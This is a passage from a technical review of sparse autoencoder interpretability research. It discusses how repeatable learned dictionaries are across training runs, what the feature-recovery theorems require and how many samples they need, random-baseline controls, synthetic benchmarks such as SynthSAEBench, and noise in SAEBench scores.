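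In the models whose important latents had been less repeatable than their other latents, bypass raised sharing among the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It reduced the error outside PC1 by 0.8–33.9%, with the largest reduction on Qwen, where it also reduced the damage to next-token prediction by 44%.

Bypass has a small advantage because it uses one extra number per token for the PC1 component. When Delisle and Tan reduced $k$ to 63 to compensate, the SAEs kept 68–80% of the reconstruction gain on three models and 99.4% on Qwen. Most of the improvement therefore came from freeing latents for other content.

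A simpler option for an already trained SAE is to exclude from the importance ranking every latent whose atom has a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1. This removed at most 4% of the active latents from the ranking. The 50 most important of the remaining latents had sharing rates of 77.5–96%, close to those from bypass. But the filter doesn't change the dictionary, so it can't improve reconstruction.

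The new rankings also gave better latents for one task. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and edited their values to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the ordinary ranking, this never worked on any of the three models. With the filtered ranking, it worked in 9% of cases on GPT-2, 32% on Pythia-1.4B and 4% on Qwen. But on four text-classification tasks, probes using standard latents and those using bypass latents differed by less than one percentage point on average for every model.

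Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary much more repeatable. After bypass, the overall sharing rate on the language models was between 44% and 68%. It rose from 48% to 61% on Qwen but fell slightly on GPT-2 and all the Pythia models. On DINOv2, the image model, it fell from 29% to 17%. Tiles are only about 1% of the active latents, so removing them could not have raised the average much.

The same arithmetic shows that tiles can't explain the dispute about L1 and TopK, which concerns the whole dictionary. With bypass, L1 still had a sharing rate of 82.4% on GPT-2, compared with 44.3% for TopK. The tie-breaking argument might extend to other directions, because L1 penalises any set of atoms that partly cancel. But Delisle and Tan show such cancellation only for latents related to PC1, and L1's lead elsewhere may also depend on which latents stay active often enough to be counted.

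### Constraints on order, weights and atoms

Other designs are meant to make dictionaries repeatable by restricting the atoms or the weights. One restriction is to order the latents, which removes some of the freedom to rearrange them and should make common features settle into the early positions. In the synthetic test described earlier, the ordered SAEs of Wang and colleagues came much closer to the true atoms than plain TopK did.

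Results on language models are less encouraging for the related Matryoshka design. Song and colleagues tested a version that uses the BatchTopK rule, so comparing it with plain BatchTopK isolates the effect of nesting fairly well. Both designs scored best at $k = 20$ on Pythia-160M and $k = 80$ on Gemma 2 2B. Nesting lowered PW-MCC by 0.14 on Pythia and 0.16 on Gemma.

This means ordering can make dictionaries less repeatable, even though Matryoshka SAEs recovered true features best on *SynthSAEBench*. The finer ordering that Wang and colleagues use may still help, since Matryoshka SAEs order only a few large blocks of latents.

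A second option is to penalise the weights, as in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. The PC1 example shows how this differs from penalising latent values. To give the value $a$ on the input $av$, a single aligned latent needs an encoder row of length 1. In the pair, each latent has half the job and needs a row of length only $1/(2\cos\theta)$. The sum of squared lengths is therefore 1 for the single latent and

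$$2 \times \frac{1}{4\cos^2\theta} = \frac{1}{2\cos^2\theta}$$

for the pair. This is smallest at $\theta = 0$, where both atoms point along $v$, so a penalty on squared encoder weights also favours alignment. But at that point the pair costs only half as much as the single latent, and $n$ identical latents would cost $1/n$.

In this simple case, duplicating an atom therefore lowers the weight penalty but leaves an L1 penalty on latent values unchanged. Each copy would match an atom in another run, raising the sharing rate without adding anything to the dictionary. The example assumes unit-length atoms and ignores the limit on active latents, which makes duplicates a greater disadvantage when an input contains many features. Anyone who uses a weight penalty should still count near-identical atoms before treating a higher sharing rate as an improvement.

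Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, restrict the atoms instead. In the strict version, every atom must be a weighted average of real activations. This rules out directions far from the data, so training runs have fewer ways to differ. Song and colleagues warn that such geometric constraints may reduce the dictionary's ability to represent activations.

For example, suppose every activation contains a feature $f_3$ together with either $f_1$ or $f_2$. Any weighted average of these activations also contains $f_3$, so no atom can represent $f_1$ alone. Every run would have the same restriction, so the runs could agree on atoms that mix the features. Subtracting the average activation first would solve the problem here because $f_3$ is constant, but it wouldn't separate features that only tend to occur together.

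Mutual feature regularisation trains several SAEs at the same time and penalises them for learning different features. Marks and colleagues (2024) found that aligning two TopK SAEs improved them, which Paulo and Belrose cite as a sign that such SAEs don't agree enough by default. Song and colleagues object that the method forces SAEs to agree without addressing why they differ.

The method also requires training at least two SAEs instead of one. Because they share a penalty for disagreeing, they are not independent, and a high agreement score between them partly measures how well training minimised that penalty. A fair test would train a second group separately, with new seeds, and compare SAEs from different groups. If those agreed more closely than ordinary SAEs do, the regulariser would have made training outcomes more predictable.

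## Why the criteria are hard to test on language-model activations

Researchers can test stability directly by training a second group of SAEs, but they can't directly test whether an SAE recovers a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of those features. They also don't know how many features there are or how many are active on a typical token, so they can't be sure that an SAE has the right number of latents or the right L0.

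### Scoring recovery without a list of features

A dictionary can get a perfect recovery score while missing most of the true features. GT-MCC averages the similarity between paired learned atoms and true features, but it uses only as many pairs as the smaller set allows. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built a reference SAE whose atoms were the 4,096 most common of 16,384 known features in synthetic data. It gets the maximum score of 1 despite missing three quarters of the features. Because a language model's true features are unknown, researchers could not tell if a dictionary made up entirely of true features covered only a small fraction of them.

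Researchers therefore use stand-ins, such as concepts that people have labelled or the latents of a larger SAE. Labels cover only the concepts someone thought to label, and a larger SAE can also contain mistakes. Measuring agreement between runs requires neither labels nor a larger SAE. But in the experiments of Song and colleagues, agreement tracked recovery closely only when the SAE had the right number of latents.

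### Conditions that nobody can check

The recovery theorems apply to any features that meet their conditions, known or unknown, but the conditions themselves are hard to check. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that it is NP-hard to compute a matrix's spark, to compute its best RIP constant, or to certify that it satisfies RIP with a given constant. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the matrix grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof for spark translates another hard problem, finding a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, into a search for dependent columns.

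Once a small set of dependent atoms has been found, a quick calculation confirms that the dictionary fails, but showing that a dictionary passes means ruling out every such set. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary of a suitable size passes the spark condition, so for spark alone this difficulty hardly matters in practice. But RIP, the more useful condition, is just as hard to compute.

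A more basic obstacle is that the conditions apply to the true dictionary, which nobody can inspect. However, Garfinkle and Hillar's version of the uniqueness theorem requires only one of the two dictionaries being compared to meet the conditions, while the other only has to stay within a size limit. Researchers could therefore check the learned dictionary and its codes instead. If these pass, any other solution that is as sparse and accurate must be close to the learned one, including the true features if they provide such a solution.

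Their theorem also relaxes the spark condition by considering only combinations of atoms that occur in the data. Suppose a dictionary has five perpendicular atoms, $e_1$ to $e_5$, and a sixth equal to $e_1 + e_3 + e_5$. Four of the six are linearly dependent, so codes with two active latents are not always unique. Suppose also that the six atoms are placed in a ring in numerical order and the data combine only neighbours. No two neighbouring pairs together contain all four dependent atoms, so the theorem can still guarantee recovery. The approximate RIP of Nelson and colleagues uses the same idea.

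Reconstruction error is harder to work around. Garfinkle and Hillar allow error up to a limit, and their bound on the difference between the dictionaries grows in proportion to that error. The corresponding limit in Nelson and colleagues' theorem is far below the error of real SAEs. For example, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs, with 64 active latents, left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant component unexplained.

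### How many samples the uniqueness theorem uses

The theorems also require enough data. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues later adapted (its journal version dates from 2015). For $d$ features with $k$ active at a time, their main result uses

$$N = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

samples, where $\binom{d}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ features from $d$. The square has a simple origin. Every combination of $k$ true features has to appear, which accounts for one factor. For each combination, another dictionary could spread the samples over $\binom{d}{k}$ combinations of its own atoms. With $k\binom{d}{k}$ samples, at least $k$ of them must share one of those combinations, which is enough to identify the subspace.

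For $k = 3$ and $d = 16$, there are 560 combinations, so the formula gives $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ samples. Nelson and colleagues used $k = 40$ and $d = 4{,}096$ and trained on 512 million tokens. For those sizes, there are about $3 \times 10^{96}$ combinations, and the formula gives about $4 \times 10^{194}$ samples.

This comparison is not conclusive, because the theorem's sample count is sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer give a smaller number, $(k+1)\binom{d}{k}$, for data in which the feature values are random. If $k + 1$ samples use the same $k$ atoms of another dictionary, they lie in a $k$-dimensional space. With probability one, random samples do this only if they also share the same $k$ true features. With exactly $k + 1$ samples per combination of $k$ true features, the other dictionary has just enough combinations to hold all the samples, so its combinations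 must correspond one to one with the true ones. This reduces the count to 2,240 for the small example and about $1.3 \times 10^{98}$ for the large one.

If the combinations are also random, that count divided by $\beta$ is a sufficient number of samples with probability at least $1 - \beta$. For the small example with $\beta = 0.05$, this is 44,800. Song and colleagues used 50,000 random samples with the same $k$ and $d$, so their data were very probably rich enough for uniqueness, even though 50,000 is far below 940,800. The recovery score of 0.97 in that test is therefore not evidence that SAEs can work with less data than theory requires.

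Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the number of different combinations. If the features form a ring and the data include every run of $k$ neighbours, $d$ combinations are enough. When $d = k^2$, the features can instead fill a square grid, with each row and each column serving as a combination. Every feature is then the only one that its row and its column have in common. For 4,096 features and $k = 64$, this requires only 128 combinations. However, the theorem still needs a huge number of samples for each one. The total for the ring is

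$$d(k-1)\binom{d}{k} + d,$$

or 17,936 for the small example and about $5 \times 10^{101}$ for the large one. That is more than Hillar and Sommer's count for random data, though this version tolerates noise.

There must also be more samples than atoms, because otherwise a dictionary with one atom per sample reconstructs everything with a single active latent. For 4,096 atoms, these results therefore put the required number of samples between about 4,000 and $10^{98}$, so they can't settle whether 512 million tokens are enough. Stronger assumptions about the features can give more practical guarantees, as in the recovery theorem of Chen and colleagues, but someone has to justify those assumptions for a language model.

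The guarantee also depends on the number of latents. Under Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions, a dictionary that reconstructs the data accurately enough has at least as many atoms as there are features, so the theorem does not cover an SAE with fewer latents than that. If each feature appears in $r$ of the required combinations, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered falls by $r - 1$ for each surplus atom. With 4,096 features and 100 surplus atoms, the theorem guarantees recovery of only 196 features for the ring with $k = 40$, where $r$ is 40, and 3,996 for the grid with $k = 64$, where $r$ is 2.

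### What a stability score depends on

Stability avoids most of these problems, but its measured value depends on how researchers set up the comparison. Under the usual cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7, two atoms count as a match even if they are about 46° apart. At that angle, just over half of each atom's squared length is perpendicular to the other atom.

Two atoms can also match a third without matching each other. If three runs learn atoms at 0°, 45° and 90° in the same plane, the middle atom matches both others with a similarity of 0.71, but the outer two are perpendicular. Whether a latent seems to appear in all three runs or only two therefore depends on which run is the reference. The matching rule usually matters less than the cutoff. When Delisle and Tan switched from nearest neighbours to one-to-one matching on GPT-2, the sharing rate of the 50 most important latents changed by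 less than 0.3 percentage points.

The choice of language model and layer can matter much more. Delisle and Tan's comparison showed that the most important latents repeat far more often in some models than in others. In Pythia-1.4B, these latents were less repeatable than the rest of the dictionary at the middle layer but not at the final one. Most stability tests use GPT-2, Pythia or Gemma 2, and results that vary this much between small models are a weak basis for predicting results in larger or newer ones.

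Testing many models takes a lot of compute because each estimate needs several runs. Suppose a latent has a 75% chance of reappearing in any other run. It will appear in both of two other runs 56% of the time and in all of eight other runs 10% of the time, so a comparison of three SAEs will often make it look perfectly stable. Gerasimov and colleagues could do 96 runs on GPT-2, but the same number would take far more compute for a large model with a wide dictionary. Nearest-neighbour matching reduces the compute needed to compare SAEs but not to train them.

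Training data also vary between studies. Nelson and colleagues used every token once. Delisle and Tan stored 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained for 20,000 steps with 4,096 activations per step, so they used each activation about 16 times on average. Such differences could change agreement between runs even when the design and the language model are the same.

The text used to collect activations could also affect SAE stability. Researchers usually use a public dataset, which may contain text unlike the language model's training data. Cho and co-authors argued in 2025 that this mismatch contributes to instability. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Cho's team reported better agreement across seeds when they trained the SAEs on text the model had generated.

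This remedy is promising because it needs no new architecture, but the result has another possible explanation. Generated text may be less varied than human writing, with fewer rare features that could differ between runs. Comparing only latents that are about equally common in both kinds of text would help test this. An SAE trained on generated text could also fit users' writing poorly, since a dictionary can stop fitting when the text changes, as Dorrell found with French and German.

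### Random networks and random dictionaries

Usefulness and interpretability can be scored without a list of true features, but a high score means little unless a random baseline scores lower. One such baseline replaces the trained language model with a network of the same type with random weights. Heap and co-authors found that SAEs trained on these random networks can still have latents with plausible automated descriptions. This is probably because even a random network gives the same word a similar activation each time, so a latent can respond consistently to particular words even though the network has learned nothing about language.

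Automated descriptions therefore can't establish that a latent represents something the model learned. Stability did better on this control in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment.

A second control keeps the trained model and randomises the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues, who had tested reconstruction with frozen random atoms, applied the same idea to other measures. Chanin reports that they found random baselines matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, which changes latent values to alter the model's output. These three tests therefore gave little evidence that the trained dictionaries were better than random ones, although they didn't prove that the trained dictionaries were no better.

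Chanin's controls include an SAE whose atoms he shuffled after training, so that each latent kept its encoder row but received another latent's atom. Sparse probing uses only the latent values, so shuffling can't change the score. An SAE could therefore score perfectly even if its atoms have nothing to do with its latents. Researchers who care about the atoms, for example for steering, need a test that involves the decoder.

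The random-network control measures how much of a score comes from the text and the network's architecture, and the random-SAE control measures how much can be achieved without learning a dictionary. If a trained SAE scored 0.80 on some test and a random one scored 0.78, training the SAE would account for only 0.02 of the score. Reporting both baselines would take little compute compared with most remedies in this field, because a random SAE needs little or no training.

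### Data with known features

Researchers can also test sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations, where they know the true features. The largest benchmark of this kind is *SynthSAEBench*, in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to imitate several properties of real activations. Feature frequencies follow a Zipf-like curve. About two thirds of the 16,384 features belong to 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its more general parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. The lengths of the activations match those at layer 10 of Pythia-160M.

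They chose fewer features than a language model probably has, but the features still overlap a good deal in 768 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have a similar amount of overlap with a billion features. Nobody knows whether it has that many, so the number of features they chose, like the strength of the correlations and the depth of the trees, is partly a guess.

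The benchmark reproduces several findings from language models. Logistic regression on the raw activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. SAE probes also perform poorly on real activations. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when those features were absent. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well, as they often do on language models.

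Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are directions, so a design that fails on synthetic data where this is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. The argument is strong when every design fails in the same way. Such a result shows, for example, that recovery can be poor even without curved or multidimensional concepts. The argument is a weaker reason to reject one particular design, because the synthetic data could be harder than real activations in some respect. This may explain the poor recovery of Matching Pursuit SAEs, as noted earlier.

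The benchmark's agreement with known findings is also not fully independent evidence. It includes correlation, hierarchy and superposition, which earlier studies had already linked to SAE failures, so it was likely to reproduce some of those failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that nobody has thought to include.

Other researchers use trained networks for which part of the answer is known. Chanin cites work by Karvonen and others on networks that play Othello and chess, where the position of every piece serves as a label. He also cites Makelov and colleagues, who used labels to build a dictionary for indirect object identification, a simple language task. For example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers can then judge an SAE's dictionary against the one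 built from labels.

These networks learned their representations through training, so the representations are more realistic than random directions. But the board state doesn't reveal which features the network uses. A network might represent whether a piece belongs to the player about to move instead of whether it is black, or use one feature for a pattern that covers several squares. An SAE that found those features could score badly against labels for single squares. The language task avoids board games but covers a tiny part of what a language model does.

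Researchers can also build a transformer whose internal algorithm they know in advance, as in InterpBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that InterpBench isn't directly applicable to SAEs because it is meant to test methods for finding circuits. A similar network with a known dictionary in superposition would provide an intermediate test between synthetic vectors and language models.

### Noise in benchmark scores

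Most researchers rely on SAEBench to test SAEs on real language models. Chanin measured its noise by running each test five times on one published Gemma 2 2B SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the test's random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. The number of latents in the table is how many each test uses or switches off.

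| Test | Latents | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | 1 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | – | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
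| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.345 | 0.039 |

These thresholds come from one SAE, so they apply only roughly to others, but some earlier results fall below them. Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary of repeatable latents differed from an ordinary one by 0.017 on one-latent probing, 0.011 on spurious correlation removal and 0.017 on targeted probe perturbation, all within the noise. Only its gain of 0.032 on automated interpretability exceeds the threshold. The four designs that Nelson and colleagues compared differed by at most 0.003 on sparse probing and 0.013 on targeted probe perturbation, so neither test separates them.

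A design's score is uncertain both because the test is noisy and because training the same design again gives a different SAE. To measure both effects, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of nested levels, with three seeds each, and scored them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants. Four were reconstruction measures, two were settings of probing on 113 datasets, and one was the part of RAVEL that scores whether latents separate related facts.

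For nine of the remaining measures, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have found a winner and might well have reported it. The measures' rankings of these similar SAEs were also barely correlated, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four SAEs that differed much more.

Squared reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any other measure, which may partly explain why researchers keep using it despite evidence that wrong dictionaries can score better on it. Its precision can show which of two SAEs reconstructs better, but doesn't make it a better measure of whether a dictionary is correct.

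### Whether benchmark scores track recovery

Chanin then checked the tests against known features by building versions of them for *SynthSAEBench*. He trained 35 SAEs, five designs at seven L0 values each, and compared each test's ranking of them with the GT-MCC ranking. In the table, 1 means that the two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one reverses the other. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, while the other tests switched off 10, 100 or 500.

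| Test | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, concepts that combine several features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing performed best, but its main weakness is that its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single common features with over 99% accuracy, although their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can therefore identify a bad SAE but is poor at distinguishing between good ones.

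Targeted probe perturbation failed in a more surprising way, because the correlation was higher for rare features than for common ones at every setting. The rare features were a control, since an SAE with 4,096 latents should mostly have learned the 4,096 most common features. A valid test should show a correlation for the common features and none for the rare ones.

Scores for spurious correlation removal agreed moderately with recovery when the test switched off 10 latents, but the perfect reference SAE still scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test switched off 500 latents, better SAEs tended to score worse. This may be because a perfect SAE has a single latent for the misleading cue, so switching off hundreds more mainly destroys information that the classifier should keep.

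On Gemma 2 2B, the 500-latent scores for both tests fell as the SAEs trained, so an SAE that had learned less would have scored higher. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. Dropping them removes two of the five SAEBench measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had led, leaving sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption.

Spurious correlation removal is a practical task, so it arguably doesn't need to track true features and can be worth measuring despite the synthetic results. Someone who wants to remove a particular bias should measure how well an SAE helps remove that bias. But the test isn't a good general measure of usefulness, since it covers only two datasets and its ranking of SAEs changes with the number of latents it switches off.

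The synthetic check also has limits. When Chanin varied the synthetic model, the correlation between recovery and scores on spurious correlation removal with 10 latents ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Part of this variation may be noise, because he used one seed for each SAE on the modified models. But a test can look valid or useless depending on assumptions about the features, and nobody knows which assumptions hold for Gemma. He couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL this way, because they need real text or a real language model.

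The success of the 113-dataset version of sparse probing suggests how to improve the other tests. It uses many more datasets than the original five and chooses the strength of the classifier's penalty by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. Until the other tests have similar improvements, researchers can train each design with several seeds and average the scores. This brings back the problem of compute, because each additional seed requires training another SAE.

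### What carries over from synthetic data

Some synthetic results have held up on language models. One is Song and colleagues' finding that common latents agree better between runs than rare ones. On both synthetic data and language models, Matryoshka SAEs combine poor reconstruction with good probing, while Matching Pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction but poor probing. *SynthSAEBench* reproduced these broad patterns while varying the strength of correlations, the feature frequencies and the depth of the hierarchy.

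Precise rankings are less reliable, even from one synthetic dataset to another. Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat BatchTopK at recovery in *SynthSAEBench*, but both designs did badly on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more, the old L1 design had the best GT-MCC. A designer could therefore choose synthetic data that favour a new architecture, even without meaning to.

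The clearest example of a synthetic-data result that didn't carry over to a language model is Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder, which was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data but not on Pythia. Synthetic data can also leave out the cause of a problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, activations have an average length of 28 and a standard deviation of only 5, so none are as extreme as the massive activations that create a dominant component in real models. An SAE could therefore do well on the benchmark and still split that component among unrepeatable latents. The toolkit lets users change any part of the synthetic model, so they could add a few very large activations along one direction to test whether the same problem appears.
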